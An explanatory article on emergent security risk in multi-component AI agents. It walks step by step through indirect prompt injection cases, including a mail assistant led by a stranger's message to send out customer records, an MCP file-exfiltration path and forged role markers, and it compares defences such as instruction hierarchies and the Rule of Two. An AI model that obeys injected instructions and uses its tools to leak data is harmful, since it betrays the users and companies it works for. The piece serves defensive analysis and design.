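# Emergent security risk in AI systems with many components: why data and control flow matter beyond single misconfigurations

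## How data and control move through an AI system, and what "emergent" means

Emergent security risk is the risk that a system is insecure as a whole even though each of its parts passes review on its own. The idea is older than today's AI, but security researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software, such as a search engine, a company database or a mail service. A component is any part of such a system that people build or review separately, such as the model, a tool, a data store, a memory, another agent or a security check. When an agent leaks data or takes a harmful action, some researchers look for the component that failed. Others look at the connections between components, because content that passes harmlessly through one component can do damage after it reaches the next. Deciding between these approaches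 requires some knowledge of what moves through an agent and how.

### The parts of an agent

Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the company's map of AI security risks, describes an agent roughly in the order a request passes through it. The application collects what the user types, along with context that nobody typed as a command, such as documents the user recently opened. A perception component processes this material and passes it to the reasoning core, which consists of one or more language models. On the way, the software combines the user's request, the system instructions (the developer's standing text about what the agent may do), the agent's memory and any outside material into a single prompt. The model responds with a plan in the form of tool calls.

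Tools are the outside services through which the agent acts. Memory keeps facts from one session to the next, so a malicious entry can persist too. Many agents also retrieve passages from a document store to ground their answers, and some query auxiliary models, such as classifiers that check for unsafe content. The last step renders the output for display. Google also treats this step as a security boundary, because an agent can leak information even through the web address of an image in its reply. The harness is the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and applies checks.

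An agent repeats this loop many times in one task. As the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the model's output selects a piece of outside software and fills in the details of the call, the agent runs it, and the result goes back to the model as additional context. The model therefore produces its fourth tool call from text that includes the result of the third.

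### Where data and control merge

Data flow is the movement of content from one component to another. Control flow is the order of actions and whatever determines that order. In a conventional program, a programmer writes the control flow in advance, and data can affect it only at the branches the programmer provided.

Keeping data and control apart has been a problem for decades. Websites used to build database queries by pasting a visitor's input into the text of a command, and attackers learned to type input that the database executed. *StruQ* (2024), which proposes a defence for language models, attributes injection flaws in general to sending control and data over the same channel, which lets crafted data pass for a command. Parameterised queries prevent this in databases. The programmer sends the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret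 the input as an instruction.

Language models have no such cure, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token, a short chunk of text, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train models to favour the real instructions, label the data or scan for attacks, but in his view these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He prefers to see the model as a confused deputy, an old term for a program that is led into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

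This argument concerns what a model can guarantee and doesn't establish how often things go wrong. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attempts the company knows of to make ChatGPT pass secrets to an outsider fail because the trained model refuses. OpenAI is describing its own product, however, and the same post describes a 2025 attack that worked half the time in testing. What a model reads can therefore determine what the agent does next, though on many runs it will not.

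*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that place instructions in content an agent will read while working, which the model then follows. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only to a web page, document or inbox that it will consult. The researchers demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own applications, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The damage depends on what the model can access. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish attacks that only elicit unsafe text from attacks that alter an application's control flow, and point out that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

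### A mail assistant with three tools

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues listed, among other threats, an attack on a personal assistant that reads mail, has access to personal data and sends mail. The running example is a version of that assistant to which a company gives three tools. The first reads incoming mail and is specified to return the text of each message unchanged. The second looks up customer records and returns them to any caller with the right authority, which the assistant has. The third sends the text it receives to the address it receives. Three reviewers test the three tools, find that each works as described, and approve them.

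OpenAI analyses such systems in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The inbox is a source because anyone can write to it, and the sending tool is a sink.

1. A stranger sends the company a message that contains instructions for the assistant. The inbox accepts it, as it accepts other mail.
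2. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the day's messages. The reading tool returns the stranger's text, and the harness adds it to the prompt that already holds the employee's request.
3. From this combined text the model produces a call for customer records that the employee's request did not require. The lookup tool checks the caller's authority, which is in order, and returns the records.
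4. The records now sit in the same context as the stranger's instructions. The model produces a call to the sending tool, with the records as the text and the stranger as the recipient.
5. The sending tool delivers the message.

The first two steps only move data, but in the third, data determines an action. The assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

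The company has lost confidentiality, which one definition in the *confidentiality* entry of NIST's online glossary describes as the property that sensitive information does not reach unauthorised entities. Whether it also lost integrity depends on the definition. NIST's *integrity* entry defines the term as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and nobody altered the customer records. Work on agents also uses "integrity" to mean how far one can trust where data came from. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes defences that label data as trusted or untrusted and count anything derived from both as untrusted. In this sense, the call in the fourth step lacked integrity because a stranger's text had helped to produce it, and the loss of confidentiality followed.

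A trust boundary is a line between areas of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the boundary between the public internet and a private network as an example, and advises that data crossing a boundary may need to be validated or blocked. The company in the example probably drew its boundary at the mail server. But the system later combines the stranger's text and the employee's request in the prompt, with no boundary between them.

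Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, work from a closely similar case reported by the security firm Snyk. An agent uses two servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. One server fetches web pages and the other converts files into plain text. A hidden instruction on a web page leads the agent to read a local file with the second server and send the contents out through the first. No message is malformed, each tool action is normal, and checking either server alone misses the path. Zheng and colleagues also ask who should have stopped it. The fetching server is responsible for network access, the converter for files, the host program for the choice of tools, and the user interface perhaps for consent. None of them is responsible for enforcing the rule that web content must not authorise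 a file read and an outgoing message. Similarly, none of the mail assistant's three reviewers is responsible for keeping strangers' mail from triggering a lookup and a reply.

Whether somebody misconfigured the assistant depends heavily on the definition. NIST's *misconfiguration* entry gives a narrow definition, a setting that violates a configuration policy, and broad ones that include any "suboptimal" configuration or any setting that permits unintended behaviour that affects security. Under the broad definitions, the decision to give one assistant all three tools becomes a misconfiguration once records leak. Nearly every breach then involves a misconfiguration by definition, which settles the dispute between the two schools without examining any cases. The narrow sense is more useful here: a misconfiguration is a setting of one component that departs from what its own specification or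 a stated rule requires. Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction. They report a violation only where a protocol's text states a requirement, and they classify departures from recommendations and gaps in the text separately.

A drawback of the narrow sense is that it rewards companies for writing no rules about their assistants. A company without such rules cannot break them, so it will appear not to be at fault for its breaches.

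### What "emergent" means

In *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity*, a short paper that does not mention AI, Xu (2014) calls a security property of a system emergent if the system's lower-level components do not have it. Xu writes that understanding such properties therefore requires considering how the components interact, not just the components themselves. Xu calls the definition informal and acknowledges that no definition of emergence is universally accepted.

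Xu's examples of emergence are worked calculations or theorems, although in ordinary speech the word often suggests something mysterious. Suppose two computer networks have 50 machines each, and every machine can attack every other machine in its network. Let β be the chance that defenders clean a compromised machine in one time step, and γ the chance that an attack succeeds over one link in one step. In the standard model Xu uses, the attack dies out if λ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix, is below β/γ, and defenders cannot wipe it out if λ is above β/γ. For a fully connected network of n machines, λ is n − 1. If β/γ is 60, both networks recover, because λ is 49 in each. If they are joined into one fully connected network of 100 machines, with β and γ unchanged, λ is 99 and the attack persists, even though no machine has become weaker. This persistence is emergent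 by Xu's definition, and it can be predicted by comparing n − 1 with β/γ.

Another example comes from cryptography, where some protocols are provably secure in isolation but insecure when a larger system runs them concurrently. Xu also counts properties that one can verify only by comparing several runs of a system, though these fit the definition less well because the runs are not separate components.

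Taken literally, the definition is also very broad. None of the mail assistant's tools can answer a customer's question alone, so the assistant's usefulness is as emergent as its leak, and calling a property emergent doesn't imply that it is harmful. An emergent security property is a security property of the whole system that nobody can identify by examining any single component, though it may well follow from the components and their connections together. The leak of customer records is emergent in this sense, and five ordinary steps explain it.

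### Four claims that often run together

Someone who calls a risk emergent may be making any of four claims, and the mail assistant does not support them all equally.

The no-fault claim is that harm can occur even when every part works within its specification. The three tools plainly did, but it is harder to say whether the model did. If its developer promised that it would never follow instructions found in mail, then the model broke its specification and the breach has a faulty component. If David C is right, no developer can honestly promise more than that the model usually resists such instructions, so a run in which it follows them falls within the specification. Much of the disagreement over the no-fault claim is about what to write in the model's specification.

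The no-local-test claim is that testing parts one at a time misses the problem. It holds for the three tools, since testing the lookup tool alone will not show a record reaching a stranger. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool calls, gives a general reason. Let K be a tool description or a skill (a reusable package of instructions that an agent can load), and let c be a context, consisting of the request, the injected text, and the results so far. Each pair of K and c produces its own distribution of possible runs. Security depends on these distributions across all contexts, and an audit of K does not enumerate them.

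*AgentRFC* (2026) also warns that security properties that hold for individual agent protocols can break when shared infrastructure connects them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) considers coding agents that share files. One agent reads a secret and writes it to disk, and another picks it up and sends it out. A policy that inspects each agent separately cannot detect the leak.

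The claim does not always hold. *SafeFlow* (2026), which tracks untrusted content through groups of agents, distinguishes unsafe links from source to sink that are visible within one local view from those that appear only after someone pieces together messages and tool calls from across the workflow. Zheng and colleagues found both kinds, with 35 failures in the specifications of five agent protocols and 30 more that arose only when protocols were combined. These are counts of failed checks that the researchers chose, so the ratio may not match that in deployed systems. Even in the mail assistant, a tester who gave the model a hostile message and dummy versions of the other tools could well see it produce the harmful call. It is debatable whether that tests one component or a small assembly.

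The no-local-fix claim is that changing one part does not remove the problem. The mail assistant is a counterexample, because removing its sending tool leaves the path without a sink, although the assistant can then no longer answer mail. If the assistant could also leak data through image addresses in the replies it displays, as Google describes, removing the sending tool would not be enough, but removing the lookup tool would still work.

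The no-prediction claim is that even a full map of the connections does not reveal the problem. The mail assistant counts against this claim too. An engineer with a diagram of the three tools and the model between them could trace the route from inbox to outgoing mail before any stranger wrote in. The diagram would not show how often the model will comply, so it is still true that a map does not reveal how likely the problem is.

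The no-prediction claim can also hold when the no-local-test claim fails. If the reading tool had a coding error that made it run attachments, a test of that tool alone could find the error, but a map of the connections would not show it. Similarly, if a system had two exits for data, each open because of its own coding error, repairing one would leave the other open, so no single repair would be enough even though each exit had a fault of its own. Accepting one claim therefore does not require accepting the others. For example, a person can agree that every part of the mail assistant met its specification and still maintain that withdrawing one permission would have kept the records from getting out.

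## The view that breaches come from faults in single components

An engineer who investigates the mail assistant's leak will probably start by looking for the part that failed. For decades, security teams have found the faulty part, given the fault an identifier, repaired it and held the supplier responsible. People who extend this practice to AI agents tend to blame either the settings, for giving the agent more power than its task required, or the model, for obeying the wrong text.

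### How vulnerability practice works

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the main public catalogue of software flaws. Its identifiers let suppliers, researchers and customers confirm that they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow an explicit or implicit security policy to be violated.

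Organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and many of them are suppliers that handle flaws in their own products. The authority whose remit fits best gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another authority to act. The published record must name at least one affected product and should list the versions in which the supplier has fixed the flaw.

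Numbering authorities decide whether a report describes one flaw or several by asking whether a supplier could fix each one independently. If a program writes past the end of its memory only when a number overflows, the overflow and the write count as a single vulnerability. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, one of these authorities, has a stricter test in its checklist, which requires that the issue can be fixed by changing the affected product alone.

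This has large practical benefits. A company can use the record to check its machines for affected versions, and another company that runs the same check will get the same answer. The supplier knows that it is responsible for the repair. Managers can track whether the number of open flaws is falling. These tasks don't require an understanding of the whole system, which often nobody has. Google aims for similar clarity about ownership in its map of agent risks, which lists who can act on each risk. For "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions by an agent, Google lists only the "model consumer", the party that builds on a model.

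The CVE Program also assigns identifiers to flaws that arise between products. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functions or specification, the number of identifiers depends on whether the other product can be used securely. If it can, each implementation that fails to do so gets its own identifier; otherwise, one identifier covers the whole problem. Someone is therefore usually responsible for the flaw. The authorities that assign identifiers also cannot reject a report merely because the product uses AI.

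The mail assistant would probably not get a CVE identifier, though, because the company built it for its own use and connected the tools on purpose. Authorities that assign identifiers should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes, and they should not assign identifiers to products that were never publicly available. Leaks like this one could be common but produce few CVE records, so a shortage of records about combinations of tools is poor evidence that those combinations are safe.

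### Blaming the settings

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) is the standard account of how settings go wrong in agents. It is part of a list of risks in language-model applications published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Excessive agency is the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the model to malfunction. On this account, builders should assume that the model will sometimes go wrong and limit the damage when it does.

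OWASP gives three root causes. An agent has excessive functionality if it can call functions that its task doesn't require, as when a tool for reading documents can also delete them. It has excessive permissions if its tools have too much access to other systems, for example through a database account that can change records when the tool only needs to read them. It has excessive autonomy if it can take high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's files, without an independent check. The remedy for the first two is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. For the third, OWASP recommends human approval of high-impact actions. It also advises builders to put authorisation checks in the systems that receive an agent's requests, so that authorisation doesn't depend on the model.

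Much of this predates AI. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "excessive agency" as an alternative term under its entry for operations that run with more privilege than they need. The match is only partial, because the entry includes functionality and permissions but not autonomy. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app builders similar advice and relies heavily on least privilege.

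One of OWASP's examples closely resembles the mail assistant. A personal assistant summarises incoming mail, so it needs to read messages, but its developer chose a plugin that can also send them. A malicious message tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP lists three ways to avoid this: a plugin that can only read, a read-only login to the mail service, or a rule that the user must review each message and press "send". A reviewer could have caught the mistake by comparing a list of the plugin's functions with a one-line description of the task, without tracing a path from the inbox to the attacker.

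The company's assistant is a harder case because it has to answer mail, so it can't be limited to a read-only tool or login. An employee could approve each reply, which would work if the employee noticed when a reply contained someone else's records, but reading every reply takes up much of the time the assistant saves.

Limiting the lookup tool is more promising, since it gives the assistant any record it requests. OWASP advises builders to run such tools with the authority of the individual user, but the user here is an employee who may well be entitled to see every record. A tighter rule would release only the record of the customer whose message the assistant is answering. The tool can't apply this rule at present because the call doesn't identify the message that prompted it. Google recommends permissions of roughly this kind, which adapt to the user's query and to trusted context. They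 are a good idea, but they require the company to track where each request came from, which involves much more than checking one tool's settings against a job description.

Security practitioners increasingly worry about excessive agency. OWASP moved it from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of its list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). However, the ranking is weak evidence about what causes breaches. Prompt injection came first, although OWASP acknowledged that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but it means the order of the list partly reflects where practitioners spend their effort.

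### Blaming the model

The stranger's message did damage only because the model acted on it. If the model had reliably treated the message as material to read rather than as an order, the same three tools with the same permissions would have been harmless. Developers who take this view try to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by how much the model should trust their source.

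Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed this ranking at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. Their opening example is another mail assistant, which reads a message from "bob" and then forwards him the entire inbox. They argue that this attack and several others work because instructions have no privilege levels. They compare a language model to a computer that runs everything in kernel mode, where code has full control of the machine. Operating systems dealt with that problem by giving programs different privileges. Wallace and colleagues wanted models to rank instructions in a similar way, with the developer's system message at the top, the user's messages below it and tool results at the bottom.

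Wallace and colleagues trained the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it fits the higher-ranked ones. They split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them, the model should ignore it if possible and otherwise refuse. For these cases, they trained the model to respond as though it had never seen the instruction. They treated every instruction in web pages or tool results as one to ignore.

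OpenAI still holds this diagnosis. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces requests for disallowed content, attempts to extract private information and prompt injection to the same root cause, that "the model may follow the wrong instruction". The company now ranks system messages first, then developers, users and tools. The paper behind that post, by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, states the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then:

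- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

In words, each level narrows the choice of responses unless it would leave none, in which case the model ignores that level.

Suppose the company's system message allows a customer's record to go only to that customer. By the time the rule reaches the tool results, it has already excluded every response that sends the records to the stranger, so the model ignores the stranger's instruction. But suppose the system message doesn't mention recipients, and the employee asks the assistant to deal with the day's messages. A response can do this and also send the stranger the records. Taken literally, the rule then requires the model to obey the stranger, because no higher-ranked instruction forbids it.

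OpenAI clearly doesn't intend this, since it also says that models should ignore malicious instructions in tool results. Under the 2024 approach, the model avoids the problem by ignoring all instructions in tool results, but that is awkward for an assistant whose job is to answer mail, because a request like "Please send me a copy of my invoice" is also an instruction in a tool result. Wallace and colleagues recognise that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be much less useful. The model therefore has to judge which of a correspondent's requests the employee would want it to carry out, and a ranking of sources can't fully settle that.

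Developers who blame the model can measure their progress in fixing it, which is a big part of this view's appeal. Guo and colleagues built training tasks from a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a hostile lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the answer. An attacking model filled in the blank, tried its message on the model in training, and revised it after seeing the result. The model in training earned rewards for answers that passed the check. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, with some loss on measures of chat quality. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the company's instruction-hierarchy tests as saturated. However, those tests cover users who try to override developers, and OpenAI measures attacks hidden in outside content separately.

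Other researchers are extending the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats violations at the top as more severe. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds training examples from pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a program for each instruction to produce the two competing answers.

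Even a model that ranks instructions perfectly depends on the harness to identify where each one came from. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes models give more weight to whatever carries a privileged label, so a wrong label does more harm in a well-trained model. It cites an attack in which forged role markers make a tool's output look as if it came from a more privileged source. This is compatible with the component view, because a harness that mislabels text is itself a faulty component. But improving the model is not enough unless the harness also labels text correctly.

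The people who blame settings and the people who blame models also disagree about how far to trust a better model. David C argues that models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, which is a reason to doubt that training can guarantee resistance to attacks that exploit this. OpenAI itself calls robustness to such attacks a "hard, open problem". OWASP's 2026 advice, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is to design the surrounding system assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. Builders can both train the model to resist attacks and restrict its permissions, but if the OWASP advice is right, training reduces the number of breaches without making it safe to leave dangerous permissions in place.

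### Whether some part could have stopped it

People who hold the component view also have reason to distrust the word "emergent". In OWASP's example, the developer gave a mail summariser permission to send mail, which it never needed. The leak is still emergent by Xu's definition, since neither the plugin nor the model would have leaked anything alone. The developer could truthfully call it an emergent failure of a complex system without mentioning that a short review of permissions would have prevented it. This is a good objection to using "emergent" as an excuse, but it doesn't show that every builder whose system leaks has skipped such a review.

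A more ambitious argument is meant to cover all cases. Harm results from a series of steps, each carried out by some component. If any of those components had refused to carry out its step, that series would have ended there. On this view, every system-level failure is therefore the failure of a component that could have stopped it.

The premises are plausible, but they don't show that any of the parts was at fault. The inbox could have rejected mail from unknown senders, and the reading tool could have removed anything that resembled a command. The model could have ignored the stranger. The lookup tool could have required a reason for the request, and the sending tool could have blocked any address that wasn't on an approved list. But the sending tool, for example, did what its specification required. To show that a part was at fault, the argument needs the further premise that a specification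 or rule required that part to stop the breach.

Without that premise, the argument would imply that the electricity supply was also at fault, since the supplier could have stopped the leak by cutting the power, and nobody would accept that. One of the main reasons to look for faulty components is to decide who should do the repair, but finding a fault doesn't help with that if all five parts are at fault for the same leak.

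Vulnerability practice is more careful than this. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation asks both whether a change to the product could fix the issue and whether the issue violates a security property that the system is designed to enforce. The company could easily change its sending tool, but nobody designed that tool to decide who may see customer records. The model's case is less clear, because it depends on what the developer promised. But the CVE Program advises authorities not to count the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability in most cases, and trained resistance to injection looks much like such a technique.

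Someone can still be responsible when no part is at fault. The company chose to combine the three tools and could have chosen differently. But anyone who blames it for combining them already accepts much of the view that the risk lies in the connections.

### What would have to be found

The component view holds only if most breaches meet three conditions. First, a component broke a specification or rule that existed before the breach. Calling the cause a misconfiguration is not enough if investigators worked out the correct setting only after seeing the damage. Second, testing that component, or comparing its permissions with its task, could have exposed the fault in advance. Third, fixing the fault would stop the harm without shutting down the service or leaving another route open.

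The case for blaming the model depends on whether models trained to resist attacks still do so when attackers adapt to them, including in tasks like answering email, where the model must carry out some of the requests it reads and ignore others.

A weaker version of the view is that, in most systems, changing one component would prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. This could be true even if investigators rarely found a faulty component, since it is compatible with every part working within its specification. It would still justify much of what security teams do now.

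## The view that the risk lies in the paths between components

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a computing company that lost its billing records even though it had a good reason for every permission involved. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some details. David C applies the paper's term, "confused deputy", to language models. The case is still one of the clearest arguments for looking at how permissions combine.

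### The compiler and the billing file

The company, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers. One of its programs was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in a system directory called SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory, including the billing file.

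A user once ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging text.

Neither permission was wrong on its own, since users need to choose where their output goes and the compiler needs to record its statistics. Hardy considers several checks the compiler could have made on the file name and rejects them all. A ban on other directories would stop users from sending output to legitimate places. A ban on SYSX would block people entitled to write there. A ban on the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. In his view, the code was correct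 when written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. To notice this at the time, a reviewer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file.

Correcting the compiler's permission settings to follow least privilege would have reduced the loss, but it would not have made the compiler any harder to misuse. The compiler needed to write to one file and its licence covered a whole directory, which looks like a case of what OWASP calls excessive permissions. A narrower licence would have protected the billing records. But the statistics file needs protection too, as Hardy notes. Even if the licence had covered only that file, a user could have named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics.

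Hardy traces the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority: the user it is working for and its own licence. When the compiler opens a file, it cannot specify which authority to use. The engineers added a system call that let a program choose, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the changes spread through the system. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

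The mail assistant has much the same structure. It works for an employee who is allowed to see customer records, and it reads text from a stranger who is not. The stranger supplies words, as Tymshare's user supplied a file name, and the assistant uses its own authority to act on them. The lookup tool then checks the caller's permission, as the operating system did, and allows the request. However, Tymshare's user could only choose which file the compiler wrote to, while the stranger can influence which action the assistant takes next. The stranger is also less certain to succeed, because the model may refuse, whereas the compiler would have written to the named file every time.

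### Rules about combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users not to give any agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Users can apply this rule without understanding much about operating systems. Untrusted content means any text or image that an attacker controls and that can reach the model. People have good reasons to want each of these abilities on its own.

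Counting abilities in this way saves a lot of work. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group at Snyk whose toxic flow analysis looks for dangerous sequences of tools, points out that a reviewer would otherwise have to consider every possible combination of tools. Twenty tools have more than a million combinations. Under Willison's rule, the reviewer can label each tool once and check whether the labels together cover all three abilities.

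The rule concerns the agent's abilities, regardless of how many components provide them. According to Willison, GitHub's official MCP server provided all three by itself, since it could read issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that expose what it had read. People who blame individual components could fairly call this server the faulty part. Willison also lists more than a dozen AI products with flaws of this kind and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route data could leave by. That is evidence against the claim that no local fix exists, at least where one vendor controls the whole product.

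His argument is stronger when users assemble the tools themselves. If someone connects one company's mail tool to another company's database tool, neither company chose the combination, and neither can do much about it. It is also harder to stop data from leaving, because any tool that can make a web request, load an image or produce a link can send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It says that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

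- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can communicate externally or change state, for example by overwriting a file or making a booking.

A new session begins when the agent restarts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the builder must provide another reliable check.

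Meta's leading example is a mail bot much like the assistant in the running example. Its builders could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The company in the running example can't ignore strangers or hide customer records from the assistant without giving up the service, so it would have to restrict or approve what the assistant sends.

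Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, the agent can browse the web freely, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems. By the end it has read untrusted content and seen private data, but it can no longer send the data anywhere. Counting properties is therefore a shortcut for preventing a complete path from an untrusted input, through something sensitive, to an action with outside effects. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from a survey of attacks in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. They note that each tool call may look harmless while the whole sequence is unsafe.

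Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's inclusion of changes of state, because his own rule covers only theft. But he objected to a diagram in which Meta marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading of B answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because builders have to decide which systems are sensitive before they can count properties, and they can't do that from a list of tools alone.

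The rules cover the following harms:

| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message leads the assistant to send out customer records | Covered | Covered |
| A stranger's message leads the assistant to delete customer records, and no data leaves the company | Not covered | Covered |
| A stranger's message leads the assistant to give the employee false information | Not covered | Not covered |
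| The assistant deletes records by mistake, with no attacker involved | Not covered | Not covered |
| An attacker uses an agent without sensitive access to send spam | Not covered | Not covered |

Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't address false answers, agents' own mistakes or spam. The loss at Tymshare resembles the deleted records in the table. A user supplied an untrusted file name, and the compiler had access to a sensitive directory and could overwrite files there, so it had all three properties in Meta's rule. Willison's rule wouldn't have covered the loss because no data left the computer.

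Builders can also count too narrowly, since the count is useful only if it includes everything that content can reach. The two coding agents that leak a secret through a shared file could each pass Meta's test. An instruction that an agent saves to memory in one session can affect the next, but a builder who trusts the agent's own memory won't count it as an untrusted input.

Both rules also depend on a weakness in one component, the model. Meta says its rule should apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, which implies that a good enough model could safely have all three properties. This partly supports people who blame the model, but the model would have to be extremely good. Willison is unimpressed by products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, since attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who made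 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

Engineers who study accidents developed a wider version of this view, mostly without attackers in mind. The best-known account comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she argues that engineers should go beyond assigning blame and learn about all the factors in an accident, including social and organisational ones. Her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, or conditions that the system must always meet. In STAMP, an accident happens when the system's controls fail to enforce a constraint on how its parts interact. The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to the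 analysis method based on STAMP, says that an accident can involve components "none of which may have failed".

One constraint on the mail assistant is that a customer's record may reach only that customer and authorised staff. STPA-Sec, the security version of the method, starts from a loss the company wants to prevent and works back to the controls that should prevent it. Slides for a *UMich Aero Lecture* on the theory include deliberate losses among accidents, so the same analysis can cover both a stranger's attack and an employee's mistake.

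Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, also distinguishes safety and security from reliability. The mail assistant's sending tool, for example, reliably delivers every message to the address it receives, including the one with the stolen records. A less reliable tool might have lost that message.

In lecture slides, Leveson lists assumptions that engineers make when they analyse a system part by part. They assume that a component behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole system, that no feedback loops connect the components, and that they can examine interactions two at a time. In her view, these assumptions no longer hold in modern systems that depend heavily on software. They don't hold for the mail assistant, because its model bases each call on the results of earlier ones.

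Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides by a computer scientist at SRI International, shows how examining pairs can fail. Let A be the mail assistant's model and inbox, B the lookup tool and C the sending tool. Let P be the property that no customer record reaches an outsider, and let Q be the property that each reply reaches the right address. Then:

- A‖B ⊢ P: with only the lookup tool, the assistant has no way to send a record out.
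- A‖C ⊢ Q: with only the sending tool, the assistant delivers its replies correctly.
- A‖B‖C ⊬ P: with both tools, the assistant can look up a record and send it to a stranger.

The symbol ‖ means that the components run together, and ⊢ means that an engineer can prove the property. Each pair's proof remains correct, but the first proof no longer applies once someone adds C. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

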